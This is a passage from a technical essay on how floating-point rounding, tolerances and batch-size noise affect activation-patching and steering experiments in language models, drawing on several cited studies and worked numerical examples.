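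So the exclusions probably aren't random. On the 24 remaining gender inputs, position-by-position matching agreed most closely with the reference, with an average gap of 0.012 logits, compared with 0.047 for KL matching and 0.085 for total-length matching. Zhang and colleagues treat this result as descriptive, which is sensible given that 18 inputs are missing. The 112 Llama inputs allow a simple check on the effect of exclusions there. Counting the three inputs that missed the tolerance, the donor's answer won in 96 cases with the reference patch and in 95 with position-by-position scaling.

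The main result shows that matching a patch's total length doesn't ensure that it has the same effect as the reference patch. On 304 new Llama inputs, all of which met the tolerance, total-length matching left an average gap of 0.181 logits from the reference effect. In 11 of the 175 cases where the reference patch made the donor's answer win, the length-matched patch did not. Matching the KL divergence reduced the gap to 0.021 logits and made the donor's answer win in all 175 cases. A length error of 0.1% can't plausibly explain the larger gap, because the median effect of the reference patch was 3.33 logits in an earlier comparison with the same model and dictionary, and 0.1% of that is about 0.003. The patches must therefore differ in direction, or in how they divide their length among positions, in ways that affect the model's output.

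KL matching tests up to 21 scaling factors on the same input it evaluates, so Zhang and colleagues use it to diagnose the remaining disagreement, not to choose strengths in advance.

They also measured direction on the stored vectors. For 504 inputs, they constructed patches that had the reference's length at every position but pointed in a different direction. The median cosine similarity with the reference was 0.834, and the median distance from it was 0.576 times its length. These numbers agree, because two vectors of equal length with cosine c are √(2 − 2c) times that length apart, and √(2 − 1.668) is 0.576. The same calculation can quickly check a readback script.

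Finally, the study replays its saved interventions and reproduces the saved outputs, including those of failed matches. A second machine also exactly reproduced every new output from a later extension of the search. The results are therefore unlikely to depend on an unrecorded setting or random variation. But a patch written to the wrong layer would also reproduce its saved output, so a replay can't replace the path tests.

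### A tolerance the format can meet

A tolerance chosen without regard to the numerical format can spoil an otherwise useful experiment. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) set a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ for models running in bfloat16 and did not meet it.

The study steers Qwen2.5-7B to put verbs into the past tense and Llama-3.1-8B to translate English into Spanish. The prompts contain worked examples with shuffled answers, and the steering vector comes from attention-head outputs averaged over prompts with correct answers. Adding this vector produced 54% of a reference effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama. (The reference effect comes from copying in the correct run's activations at all the remaining layers.)

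A supplementary test compared each steering vector with a nearly orthogonal control vector meant to have the same length and, according to a linear approximation, the same effect on the answer. After conversion to bfloat16, the relative length errors reached 9.81 × 10⁻⁵ in Qwen and 1.24 × 10⁻⁴ in Llama. Shih and colleagues call the test inconclusive and do not relax the tolerance or rerun the experiment.

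The failure was predictable from the size of bfloat16 rounding errors. Rounding a vector to bfloat16 typically gives an error about 0.16% as long as the vector. If that error is scattered across the 3,584 dimensions of Qwen's residual stream, its component along the vector changes the vector's length by a fraction of about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, more than twice the tolerance. If these changes in length are roughly normally distributed, about 70% of attempts would fail, and the largest change in 128 prompts would be near 10⁻⁴.

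Shih and colleagues were right not to loosen the criterion after seeing the data, since researchers who do that can justify accepting almost anything. But they chose a poor criterion. A 0.01% difference in length is very unlikely to explain the large gaps between the control's effects (0.097 in Qwen and −0.137 in Llama) and those of the steering vectors (0.544 and 0.824). They could also have met the original tolerance by measuring the stored length, adjusting the scale to correct the discrepancy and casting again.

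Readback would be more informative for the study's small edits, because rounding is most likely to damage short vectors. The steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the shuffled and correct runs, and shrinking them to that length reduced their effects to 0.007 and 0.017. Rounding probably didn't cause this null result, because copying the correct run's activation at the same layer also had small effects (0.014 and −0.015), and a copy between two bfloat16 runs has no rounding error. Recording the realized displacement would settle directly whether rounding was responsible.

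To set a tolerance on length, a researcher can start with the smallest error that the format allows. Dividing the typical rounding error, 0.4u‖h + v‖, by ‖v‖ gives the relative error, ε. In n dimensions, the part of the error along v changes the length of the displacement by a fraction of about ε/√n in either direction. The part at right angles to v always makes it longer, by a fraction of about ε²/2. For a stream 4,096 numbers wide, this gives:

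| Length of v relative to h | Length error in bfloat16 | Length error in float16 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | ±0.003% | ±0.0004% |
| 10% | +0.01% ± 0.02% | ±0.003% |
| 1% | +1.2% ± 0.2% | +0.02% ± 0.03% |

By this estimate, the 0.1% tolerance that Zhang and colleagues use is realistic for edits longer than about 0.6% of the activation in float16 and about 5% in bfloat16. The 0.001% tolerance that Shih and colleagues chose is too strict for bfloat16 at any edit size. These numbers are rough because real coordinates vary widely in size. It is more reliable to record a few activations, add v, cast the sums and measure the errors before running the experiment.

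The largest acceptable error depends on the difference between the effects being compared. If the effect grows roughly in proportion to the length of the edit, a 1% length error changes an effect of 0.544 by about 0.005, which is negligible compared with the gap between 0.544 and the control's 0.097. Any tolerance between the format's typical error and the largest acceptable error is reasonable, provided the researcher chooses it before looking at the outcomes. If the format's typical error is above the acceptable limit, the experiment needs a larger edit or a more precise format.

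### What the comparison can detect

The script that compares two vectors also has limits. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2026) measures these limits while auditing language models for leaks from later tokens to earlier ones. The audit runs a model on two sequences that differ only in the last token, then records the largest difference between the activations at all earlier positions. In a correct model, this difference is exactly zero at every layer. If the difference isn't zero, the first layer where it exceeds a threshold should be the source of the leak.

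To find the smallest leak that the audit could trace to the right layer, Kim and colleagues injected leaks of different strengths into SmolLM2-135M at layers 1, 15 and 28:

| Format | Threshold 10⁻⁶ | Threshold 10⁻¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| float32 | 10⁻⁶ (10⁻⁷ at layer 28) | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| float64 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹³ (10⁻¹⁴ at layer 28) |

With the higher threshold, rounding makes float32 look more sensitive than float64. At layer 15, the float64 difference is 0.679 times the strength of the leak, so a leak of 10⁻⁶ produces a difference of 6.79 × 10⁻⁷. This is below the threshold, and the float64 check correctly doesn't report it. The float32 check reports it only because rounding pushes the measured value above the threshold.

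For weaker leaks, float32 either overestimates the difference or misses it entirely. At a strength of 10⁻⁹, it gives a difference of 1.49 × 10⁻⁸ at layer 15, about 22 times too large. At 10⁻¹¹ and below, the leak is too small to change any stored number, so the difference is exactly zero and lowering the threshold doesn't help detect it.

These limits don't matter when reading back a bfloat16 or float16 edit, because float32 resolves much smaller differences than either format. They matter when the model itself runs in float32 or float64. If the measuring script casts recorded float64 values to float32, it can erase the error it is meant to find. For example, 100.2 stored in float64 differs from 100.2 stored in float32 by about 0.000003, but casting both to float32 before subtracting gives zero. The script should convert the less precise value to the more precise format before subtracting.

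A result of exactly zero can also mean that the measurement isn't working. Three Falcon-H1 models passed the audit with no difference at any layer, but when Kim and colleagues injected leaks, the audit detected none. The models had loaded incorrectly and were producing the same output whatever the input. Kim and colleagues now accept a clean result only if the audit detects faults injected into the same loaded model.

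A readback script can fail in a similar way if its "intended" and "written" vectors are two names for the same tensor, because their difference is then zero whatever the model receives. To rule this out, the researcher can change one coordinate of the intended vector by one spacing and confirm that the comparison fails. Using prompts as long as those in the experiment also helps. Several models first passed the audit on 48-token sequences, but one of the leaks found later, in Zamba2-1.2B, appears only in sequences longer than the model's 256-token processing chunks.

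When a difference is small but not zero, Kim and colleagues vary the size of the change they make to the later token's input. In Zamba2, increasing this change from 10⁻⁴ to 1 raised the difference at earlier positions from 0.000025 to 0.0075. In Granite-4.0-H-Tiny, the difference stayed near 0.000013, so they attributed it to rounding. At 10⁻⁴ the two models gave similar differences, so a single measurement at that size could not have separated them.

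The same test works for readback. If the steering vector v is much shorter than the activation, making v ten times longer should leave ‖d − v‖ about the same size when the difference comes only from rounding. If a bug multiplies v by the wrong factor, ‖d − v‖ will grow tenfold.

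## Running the model in float32

A readback measures how rounding changed an edit, but it doesn't undo the change or measure rounding in later blocks. Running the whole model in float32 reduces rounding in both the edit and the later blocks, because float32's rounding errors are 65,536 times smaller than bfloat16's. For an edit 1% as long as the activation, the typical error falls from 16% of the edit's length to about 0.0002%.

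Float32 also makes small effects visible on a single prompt. Suppose an edit raises a logit of about 20 by 0.05. Bfloat16 values near 20 are 0.125 apart, so the measured change on any one prompt is either zero or much too large. Float32 can record the change almost exactly.

### The same perturbations in both formats

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Approximate*, repeated a set of perturbation experiments in both formats. They mainly studied Déjà View, a model that turns photographs of a scene into camera positions and 3D geometry by applying the same transformer block 16 times. They ran it twice on each scene, once normally and once with an approximation that needs less compute at a single step, such as averaging neighbouring image patches. Later steps ran as usual, so the difference between the runs shows how much of the error remains. They did the same with three models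 that have ordinary stacks of layers, and also injected random errors of matching size.

The retained fraction is the size of the error at the end of the run divided by its size just after the injection. To calculate the size, the study divides the length of the difference between the two runs at each image patch by the length of the unperturbed state, averages this over the patches, and multiplies by the average length of the unperturbed state. Without the multiplication, an error of constant size would seem to shrink, because the state grows during the run. An error that starts at 0.5 and ends at 0.2 has a retained fraction of 0.4.

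The median ratio of the float32 retained fraction to the bfloat16 one was 0.35 for injected errors below 1% of the state and 0.98 for errors of 5% or more. The retained fraction of small errors was therefore typically almost three times as large in bfloat16 as in float32, while that of large errors barely differed. At a ratio of 0.35, a model that dampens an error to 40% of its original size in float32 would seem to amplify it to 114% in bfloat16.

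The inflation comes from rounding in the later steps. When Zhang and colleagues repeated an unperturbed run, the difference was exactly zero, because both runs rounded the same numbers in the same way. A perturbation gives the later steps different numbers to round, so the rounding errors no longer cancel. A null test can't detect this noise, because it appears only when an edit changes the activation's values.

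Suppose the state has length 100, 40% of any injected error survives, and rounding adds a difference of length 0.5 at right angles to it:

| Injected error | Left at the end without rounding | Left at the end with rounding | Ratio of retained fractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.06 | 0.97 |

The same amount of noise nearly triples the small result and changes the large one by 3%, close to the pattern in the study.

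Another result suggests that the float32 measurements are largely free of rounding noise. The study scaled the injected errors to a quarter, half and all of their original size. In 54 of 60 conditions, the largest retained fraction across the three sizes was less than 1.10 times the smallest. A fixed amount of rounding noise would have raised the fraction as the injected error got smaller.

The 0.35 figure leaves out conditions where the bfloat16 retained fraction was zero or negative. A fraction calculated from lengths can't be negative, so in these conditions there was probably no difference left at the end of the bfloat16 run. Bfloat16 hid the surviving error there instead of inflating it, and the ratio would have been infinite. Leaving these conditions out lowers the median, but the study doesn't report how many there were. The study also excludes scenes where the injected error was 10⁻⁹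 or less, which avoids dividing by a number close to zero. It reports no ratio for errors between 1% and 5%, and the limits could be different in a language model.

### What float32 doesn't fix

Running the model in float32 does not fix an edit that never reaches the next computation. It can also hide a bug in a hook that converts the activation to float32 and edits the result in place without returning it. The conversion makes a copy if the model runs in bfloat16, so the edit is lost, but it makes no copy if the model is already in float32, so the edit works. A researcher who sees an effect only in float32 could then mistake this coding error for a rounding problem. The path tests therefore need to pass in both formats.

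Float32 also can't restore digits that the weights have already lost. This doesn't matter if the developer published the weights in bfloat16, because no more precise version is available. But if the published weights are in float32, loading them in bfloat16 and then converting the model to float32 gives a different model from loading them in float32 directly.

In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of rounded weights on TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. The model answered 100 maths questions using greedy decoding, which always picks the token with the highest logit. Bfloat16 and float16 runs gave identical answers to 41 questions. When the weights stayed rounded to those formats but all the arithmetic used float32, 88 answers matched. When both runs also used float32 weights, all 100 matched, so the remaining 12 differences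 came from rounding the weights.

Some matrix products on float32 tensors also use less than float32 precision. NVIDIA GPUs have a faster mode called TF32, which keeps only 10 of the 23 fraction bits of each input, the same number as float16. The tensors remain in float32, so a readback would match the intended vector even though the next matrix product uses a less precise version of its input.

PyTorch turned TF32 off by default for matrix products in version 1.12 but left it on for convolutions, which most language models don't use. A call to `torch.set_float32_matmul_precision("high")` anywhere in the program, including in an imported library, can turn TF32 on for matrix products, so setting the mode explicitly is safer than relying on the default. *Vega-Fafnir* (Khan and Kumar R, 2026), a study of rounding in text generation, disabled TF32 for its float32 comparison.

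### Memory and time

In float32, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take 32 gigabytes, at four bytes each, compared with 16 gigabytes in bfloat16. The key-value cache and any saved activations also double in size. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cache holds 65,536 numbers per token, so a 4,000-token prompt takes about 1 gigabyte in float32. The float32 model fits on an 80-gigabyte H100, but not on a 24-gigabyte consumer card that could run it in bfloat16.

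The slowdown depends on the hardware and the task. Du and colleagues found that float32 increased the time per answer by 38% for TinyLlama generating text one token at a time on an A10G, a smaller data-centre GPU. A patching run could slow down more, because it usually processes a whole prompt at once, which depends more on arithmetic speed.

LayerCast saves most of the extra memory by keeping the weights in bfloat16 and converting them to float32 one layer at a time. Du and colleagues describe this earlier method but didn't test it. One block of Llama 3.1 8B takes about 0.9 gigabytes in float32, and the matrix that produces the logits takes 2.1 gigabytes, so the model would need roughly 18 gigabytes for weights instead of 32. If the published weights are in bfloat16, this loses no precision compared with converting the whole model.

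### Is the float32 model the one people use?

Most people run large models in 16 bits, so a float32 experiment may describe a computation that few users encounter. If bfloat16 rounds a steering vector away, adding it to the deployed model does nothing, however well it works in float32. Float32 is better for studying what a direction does in the network that the weights define, while the deployed format is better for testing what adding the vector does in practice. Zhang and colleagues similarly trace errors through the model in float32 but measure the speed and accuracy of their faster version with bfloat16 autocast.

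The model's top next token is usually the same in float32 and bfloat16. Khan and Kumar R compared the two formats on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, using 43 maths prompts and the answers the model had generated in bfloat16. At every position, both versions received the same preceding tokens, regardless of their own predictions. Their top tokens differed at 34 of 5,380 positions, or 0.63%.

Bfloat16 and float32 runs choose different top tokens about as often as two bfloat16 runs do. The study is mainly about speculative decoding, in which a cheap method guesses several tokens and the model checks them all in one pass. This changes the shape of the matrix products, which changes the order in which the GPU adds numbers. On 42 prompts from the same set, speculative decoding chose a different top token from ordinary decoding at 37 of 5,253 positions (0.70%), although both used bfloat16. Speculative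 decoding disagreed with float32 at 24 positions, and ordinary decoding did at 34.

These results weaken the objection, because there is no single bfloat16 computation that everyone uses. The float32 run's next-token choices differed from those of ordinary decoding no more than the choices from another common way of running the same model did. But this comparison covers only unedited runs, so it doesn't show that a small edit has the same effect in both formats.

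### Why a few different tokens change most answers

Agreement looks much worse for whole answers. Du and colleagues generated answers of up to 256 tokens to 100 maths questions, separately in each format. The bfloat16 and float32 answers were identical for only 42% of questions with TinyLlama and 23% with Qwen2.5-3B.

An answer counts as different if even one token changes, so a small chance of change per token becomes a large chance over a long answer. If each token has a probability p of changing, and the changes are independent, an answer of n tokens stays the same with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.63% and n at 170, roughly the average length that Du and colleagues report for these questions, that probability is 34%. This is between their two figures, even though the 0.63% comes from a different model.

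The changes aren't independent, because some prompts have many more near-ties for the top token than others. When changes cluster in fewer prompts, more of the other answers stay intact. Khan and Kumar R also compared speculative and ordinary decoding on 60 multiple-choice and sentence-completion prompts. The top token changed at 147 of 7,552 positions. From this rate, the formula predicts that about 92% of answers would differ, but 80% did.

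As in the key-value-cache experiment, once two runs produced different tokens, each continued from different text. Of the 59 TinyLlama answers that differed between bfloat16 and float16, 24 also differed in length, one pair by 236 tokens.

The first change nearly always occurs where the top two logits are close. Khan and Kumar R recorded 296 first differences between ordinary bfloat16 decoding and three other ways of running the same model. The top two logits were at most 0.375 apart at those points, while the median gap over all positions was 3.12.

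In patching experiments that measure a logit difference after a fixed prompt, the per-token rate is the better guide because the difference comes from one position. The much higher per-sequence rate applies to experiments that score generated answers.

Different wording often leads to the same result, but not always. With Qwen2.5-3B, Du and colleagues found that bfloat16 and float16 produced identical code for only 26.2% of programming problems, yet 97.6% of the problems had the same test outcome. On 100 maths questions, 9 answers were right only in bfloat16 and 10 only in float16, so total accuracy was 27% in bfloat16 and 28% in float16. But if a patching experiment counted wrong answers that became right, 10 changes from rounding alone could look like an effect of the patch.

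### Repeating a subset in float32

A reasonable compromise is to keep the main experiment in 16 bits and use float32 where it helps most:

1. Compute the edited activation in float32, cast it once to the model's format, and check it with a readback.
2. Before looking at the results, choose a random subset of prompts and include the smallest edits in the experiment.
3. Load the model in float32 with TF32 off, and repeat both the edited and unedited runs on that subset.
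4. For each prompt, subtract the unedited result from the edited one within each format, then compare the two effects.

The prompts to rerun in float32 should be chosen at random, because prompts with unusually large effects often have large errors in the same direction as the effect. If a researcher reran only those, the effects would tend to shrink even if float32 made no difference on average. Both runs should also process the same tokens, so that one different token choice can't change the rest of the text. The float32 run needs its own recorded donor activations, since those from the bfloat16 run already contain rounding errors.

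Suppose the average effect is 0.30 logits in bfloat16, and on 50 of the prompts the float32 effect is 0.01 lower on average. If the difference between the formats has a standard deviation of 0.1 across prompts, its average has a standard error of 0.1/√50, or about 0.014. Rounding could then account for only a small part of the 0.30. If the original effect had been 0.02, most of it could still have come from rounding, and a larger subset would be needed to check. A clear difference between the formats would show that precision matters, but finding out whether the cast or the later arithmetic caused it would require further runs.

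If the full float32 model doesn't fit in memory, float16 may be a useful substitute. Du and colleagues found that float16 matched 90% of the float32 answers for TinyLlama and 82% for Qwen2.5-3B, while bfloat16 matched 42% and 23%. Float16's narrower range is a risk, though, and some Qwen-family models in the study produced NaNs in float16.

Copying activations from a more precise run into a bfloat16 run is harder to interpret. Du and colleagues copied float16 activations into bfloat16 runs of TinyLlama at 34 steps where the model had produced different tokens in the two formats. Copying one layer's output switched the result to the float16 token about 36% of the time, averaged over the first 21 layers they tested. They conclude that arithmetic in the bfloat16 run matters more than the activations it receives.

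But copying only the token embeddings, before any layer had run, switched the choice in 10 of the 34 cases (29%). The two formats' embeddings should be almost identical once both are in bfloat16, so tiny changes probably switched choices that were already nearly tied. That makes 29% a better baseline than zero, and the 36% for the earlier layers is barely above it. The rates for the last layer (65%) and the final normalisation (71%) are much higher, which is better evidence that those activations affected the choice.

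## When numerical error changes a conclusion

Suppose a steering vector 1% as long as the activation raises a logit difference by an average of 0.05 over 100 prompts in a bfloat16 model. A researcher who relies on path tests would accept this result once the tests pass, assuming that rounding is too small to matter. One who reads back the stored vector would find a rounding error of about 16% of the vector's length and would report 0.05 as the effect of the vector as stored. One who insists on float32 would wait to see whether the effect also appears in float32.

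The researcher can measure whether rounding could produce an effect of 0.05. How to resolve the other disagreements depends on the claim. A claim about a direction in the network concerns the intended vector, so it should hold in any format precise enough to represent that vector. A claim about the deployed model only has to hold in the deployed format, because it concerns the vector that was actually written.

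### Why the same input can give different logits

The numerical noise floor is how much the measured output varies because of arithmetic alone, with no intended change. Much of this variation comes from the order in which the GPU adds numbers. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and the next bfloat16 number, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If either small number is added to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and the same happens when the other is added.

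Thinking Machines Lab's 2025 post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argues that this variation usually comes from changes in batch size, which alter the order of the additions. When the batch is large, a kernel (a program that carries out one operation on the GPU) can give each core whole sums to compute. With a small batch, that would leave cores idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores and combine the parts afterwards. People often blame parallel threads that finish in an unpredictable order, but the post argues that this is rarely the cause, because repeating a matrix product on the same data gives the same bits every time.

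A prompt's logits can therefore depend on how many other prompts the model is processing. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

Hardware and batch size can also change a model's measured accuracy. Yuan and colleagues ran models with 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. For one reasoning model on a set of competition maths problems, the standard deviation of accuracy across these combinations was 9.15 percentage points in bfloat16, 5.74 in float16 and zero in float32.

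### Noise that comes in steps

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured the effect of batch size so they could train models to resist it. They ran the same sequences through Qwen2.5-0.5B twice one at a time and once in batches of 32, then recorded how batching changed the gap between the top two logits at 32,640 positions. The two unbatched runs gave the same top token at every position.

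| Format | Smallest nonzero change in the gap | Standard deviation | 99.9th percentile | Top token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 0.000001 | 0.000012 | 0.000055 | 0 times |
| float16 | 0.0078 | 0.0105 | 0.047 | 45 times |
| bfloat16 | 0.0625 | 0.084 | 0.375 | 320 times |

The smallest change is exactly 8 times larger in bfloat16 than in float16, a ratio the study emphasizes. This ratio follows from the formats alone, since bfloat16 has three fewer fraction bits. The other columns are better evidence that the noise itself scales with the spacing. The 99.9th percentile is also 8 times larger, and the standard deviation is 7.9 times larger.

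About half of the changes were exactly zero in each 16-bit format, compared with about 5% in float32. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty explain that the error is often smaller than one spacing, so rounding removes it. Two equal bfloat16 logits can therefore come from slightly different computations. The zeros also make the median a poor measure of the noise, because in this experiment it would be close to zero even though one change in a thousand exceeds six spacings.

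The noise disappears completely at some input shapes, so measuring it at only one shape can miss it. In a related bfloat16 test, changing the batch size made no difference with sequences of 512 tokens. With 384 tokens, batches of 8 or 16 changed more than half of the gaps, while a batch of 32 changed none.

### What batch-invariant inference fixes

A batch-invariant kernel gives a prompt the same output whatever else is in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab achieved this by always adding numbers in the same order, and all 1,000 answers to a prompt about Richard Feynman were then identical. The change slowed a test workload from 26 seconds to 42.

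Most later work tries to reduce that overhead. *LLM-42* (2026) keeps the fast kernels for generating tokens and checks the results against a deterministic recomputation. *CoRun* (2026) pads inputs so that the kernels always receive the same shapes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant kernels that add little overhead to a production model's training and inference.

*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) addresses a remaining problem, which is that serving engines choose between kernels according to the current load. In one engine, changing only the load changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 maths questions. The engines' own deterministic modes prevent this but take 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. Xin and colleagues fix only the values that let the batch influence the choice of kernel, and report 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard latency.

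The easiest precaution to adopt in a patching sweep is to give every run the same batch size and padded length, so that the software is unlikely to change the order of addition. This only makes the results repeatable, because a batch-invariant bfloat16 model still rounds at every layer and makes the same errors each time. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) also points out that batch-invariant kernels can give different results on different types of GPU.

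### Measuring the floor for a patching sweep

A sweep often computes the unedited baseline once, alone, and then runs the patches in large batches. This can create a false effect. If the baseline's logit difference is 0.125 higher when the prompt runs alone than in a batch, every patch on that prompt will seem to lower it by 0.125, including those that do nothing. On a plot of layers and positions, this would look like a faint effect across the whole network.

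*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by measuring each baseline in the same batch as the patched run. The paper studies whether a model answers a multiple-choice question itself or accepts a score loss to consult an expert, and it patches the residual stream between prompts that describe the loss differently. The precaution is worthwhile because the models run in bfloat16.

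With matched baselines in place, a researcher can measure the remaining noise on a small part of the sweep:

1. Run the unedited prompts twice in the sweep's own batches. The results should match exactly. If they don't, a kernel is varying from run to run.
2. Pick some patches, including weak ones, and repeat them with their baselines at other batch sizes. For each prompt, record how much the effect (patched minus unedited) changes.
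3. Return to the original batch size and replace the patch with a tiny edit that moves every coordinate one spacing up or down at random. Record the change in the output.
4. Use a high percentile of these changes as the floor for a single prompt, and their standard deviation to work out the floor for averages.

The tiny edit reveals rounding noise that a null test misses. It probably overstates this noise slightly, because storing a vector changes each coordinate by at most half the spacing between adjacent representable numbers.

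The alternative batch sizes must also change the logits, or comparing them won't measure rounding noise. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found that each batch size acted like a new random sample of rounding noise, and activations from batches of 4 and 8 differed about as much as those from batches of 4 and 16. But Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found identical noise statistics for batches of 16, 32 and 64, probably because the software added numbers in the same order for all three.

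*Factorized Context Attention* (2026) measures a noise floor by running Qwen3-4B on 225 multiple-choice questions, first in batches of 8 and then one at a time. Repeated runs at the same batch size gave identical results. Changing the batch size moved the answer scores by a median of 0.25 and a maximum of 1.75, and changed five or six answers in the two settings tested. The number of correct answers changed by at most three, so the paper treats differences of three or fewer correct answers as noise.

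That threshold is a little low, because it relies on very few comparisons. If six answers change and each is equally likely to gain or lose a mark, the total will change by at least four marks about 22% of the time. Repeating the test at several batch sizes would give a safer estimate.

Suppose the noise in the steering result at the start of this section has a standard deviation of 0.084, as in the bfloat16 row of the table. On one prompt, an effect of 0.05 would be indistinguishable from noise. If the noise is independent across prompts, averaging over 100 of them reduces its standard deviation to 0.084/√100, or 0.0084. The effect is about six times that, so this kind of noise is unlikely to explain the result. In a sweep, the number of patches tested also matters. Among the 2,240 patches in the Llama sweep, about two would exceed the 99.9th percentile of the noise by chance.

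Changing the batch size can't reveal an error that stays the same in every batch. If rounding erases the same large coordinate of a steering vector on every prompt, the measured effect will be wrong by a similar amount each time, and using more prompts won't reduce the error.

A larger edit would be easier to distinguish from the noise, but it also changes the experiment. In one test on Déjà View, Zhang and colleagues found that 77% of an injected error remained at the end of the run when they scaled it to a quarter of its original size, 85% at full size and 125% at double size. The same model can dampen small errors and amplify large ones, so researchers can't always infer a small edit's effect from a large one's.

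### Near-ties and small denominators

Noise too small to change an average logit difference can still change which token has the highest logit. In another float16 run by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, batching changed the top token at 62 of 32,640 positions. At all 62, the top two logits had been less than 0.05 apart, which was true of only 4.3% of positions overall. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, two bfloat16 runs reached the same point in an answer with different top tokens. One run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

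A patching metric that counts changed answers has the same weakness. It can count an effect of 0.01 logits as a complete success on one prompt and an effect of 2 logits as nothing on another. You et al. record whether the model chooses the expert, but they base their significance tests on the margin, the log-probability of consulting the expert minus that of the most likely answer. The margin shows whether a changed decision came from a large shift or a near-tie.

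Rounding to bfloat16 can also create ties between logits. *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the logits in Pythia-70M, a small language model, have a median of 1,061, while the top two typically differ by 0.73. Bfloat16 numbers of that size are 8 apart, so rounding usually makes the top two equal or puts them 8 apart. Subtracting the same number from all the logits in float32, before any rounding, would avoid the problem without changing the probabilities.

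Dividing by a small number magnifies noise in a different way. The normalised patching score is

s = (p − r) / (d − r),

where p, r and d are the logit differences in the patched, recipient and donor runs. If arithmetic adds small errors e_p, e_r and e_d to them, the score changes by approximately

(e_p − s·e_d − (1 − s)·e_r) / (d − r).

In the John and Mary example, d − r is 6.539, so an error of 0.125 in the patched run changes the score by only 0.02. If d − r were 0.25, the same error would change the score by 0.5, and a patch that did nothing would seem to restore half of the behaviour. An error in the donor or recipient run can also reduce the denominator, d − r, to zero or reverse its sign. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) restricts the usual reading of the score to cases where the denominator is positive and not too small.

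A few prompts with a small d − r can dominate an average. Suppose d − r is 6 on one prompt and 0.25 on another, the patch has no real effect, and noise adds 0.125 to each patched run. The average of the two scores is 0.26. Dividing the sum of the numerators by the sum of the denominators gives 0.04. The researcher can also exclude prompts with a small d − r, as long as they choose the cutoff from the unpatched runs before looking at any patching results.

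Numerical error can also affect gradient-based estimates of patching effects. Attribution patching saves time by estimating each effect as the change in an activation multiplied by the output's gradient with respect to that activation. *More Bits Won't Fix It* (2026) compared bfloat16 and float32 gradients in Gemma-4-12B on long image prompts. Their median cosine similarity was 0.98 or higher in blocks 4 to 6, but only 0.02 and 0.01 in the two lowest blocks. An attribution map based on such gradients could look reasonable in blocks 4 to 6 but be almost random in the lowest two. Running a few of the estimated patches in full would reveal this.

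### Why a random change of the same size isn't enough

You and colleagues also compare each patch with a random perturbation of equal length. They calculate the effect as

(patched − its baseline) − (random − its baseline),

with each baseline from the same batch. The subtraction removes any average effect that comes from disturbing the model by that amount, including the rounding differences that follow. In 18 of 36 comparisons, patches in both directions shifted the margin as predicted, after correction for multiple tests.

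Their other control is a self-patch, which tests the code and not the noise floor. The paper doesn't report its result separately.

Gemma-4-E4B, one of the models they patched, provides another control. Its last 18 layers reuse keys and values from earlier layers, so from layer 23 onward, later computation reads the residual stream only at the final position. A patch at any other position there should have exactly zero effect, so any effect that appears must come from a mistake or numerical noise.

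Equal-length random controls also don't prove that rounding is harmless. *Accuracy is not compatibility* (Ding and Qin, 2026) reports a case where five random changes as large as the rounding error left the output unchanged, but the rounding error changed it.

Evo 2 is a DNA language model that uses FP8, an 8-bit number format, for some of its matrix products. The H100 GPU keeps only 13 fraction bits while summing these products and cuts off the rest, which makes the sums slightly too small. Newer Blackwell GPUs compute the sums more accurately, but two of the three Evo 2 models tested fail on them. On Blackwell, the 40-billion-parameter model predicted the next DNA base correctly 25.7% of the time, about as often as guessing among the four bases, compared with 91.7% on an H100.

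In the 1-billion-parameter version, Ding and Qin traced the failure to the first FP8 matrix product. They recorded the residual stream after the first block's addition, once with H100-style sums and once with the more accurate ones, and took the difference. Then they added either this difference or a random vector of the same length to the H100-style run:

| Change to the residual stream | Loss (expected 0.5020) |
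|---|---|
| The actual difference between the two kinds of arithmetic | 1.2488 |
| Five random changes, matched in length at every token to within 1% | 0.5023–0.5027 |

The direction of an error, or its pattern across tokens, can therefore matter far more than its size. The damage also set in abruptly, since adding 75% of the actual difference narrowly exceeded the test's tolerance but did not destroy the model's predictions.

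The residual-stream test used only four prompts and one model, so it doesn't show that bfloat16 rounding often ruins patching experiments. The model's first block is also unusually sensitive to rounding, because its output nearly cancels the vector already in the stream, which makes the error about 13 times larger relative to what remains. But the result does show that researchers can't use random vectors to prove that a particular numerical error is harmless, and have to test the actual error instead.

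Summing the same FP8 numbers in float32 also broke the 1-billion-parameter model, with a loss of 1.2480. This model works partly because of the H100's less accurate arithmetic. A patching result therefore may not need to hold in higher precision, since it could disappear in float32 and still be true of the model people use.

### Three runs that separate the errors

When researchers disagree about whether rounding explains a result, three versions of the same edit can settle the matter. First, record the residual stream h at every position of the chosen layer in the 16-bit model. Compute h + v in float32 at the edited position, and make a second copy rounded to the model's format. Then run:

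- **A:** the float32 vector in a float32 model
- **B:** the rounded vector in the same float32 model
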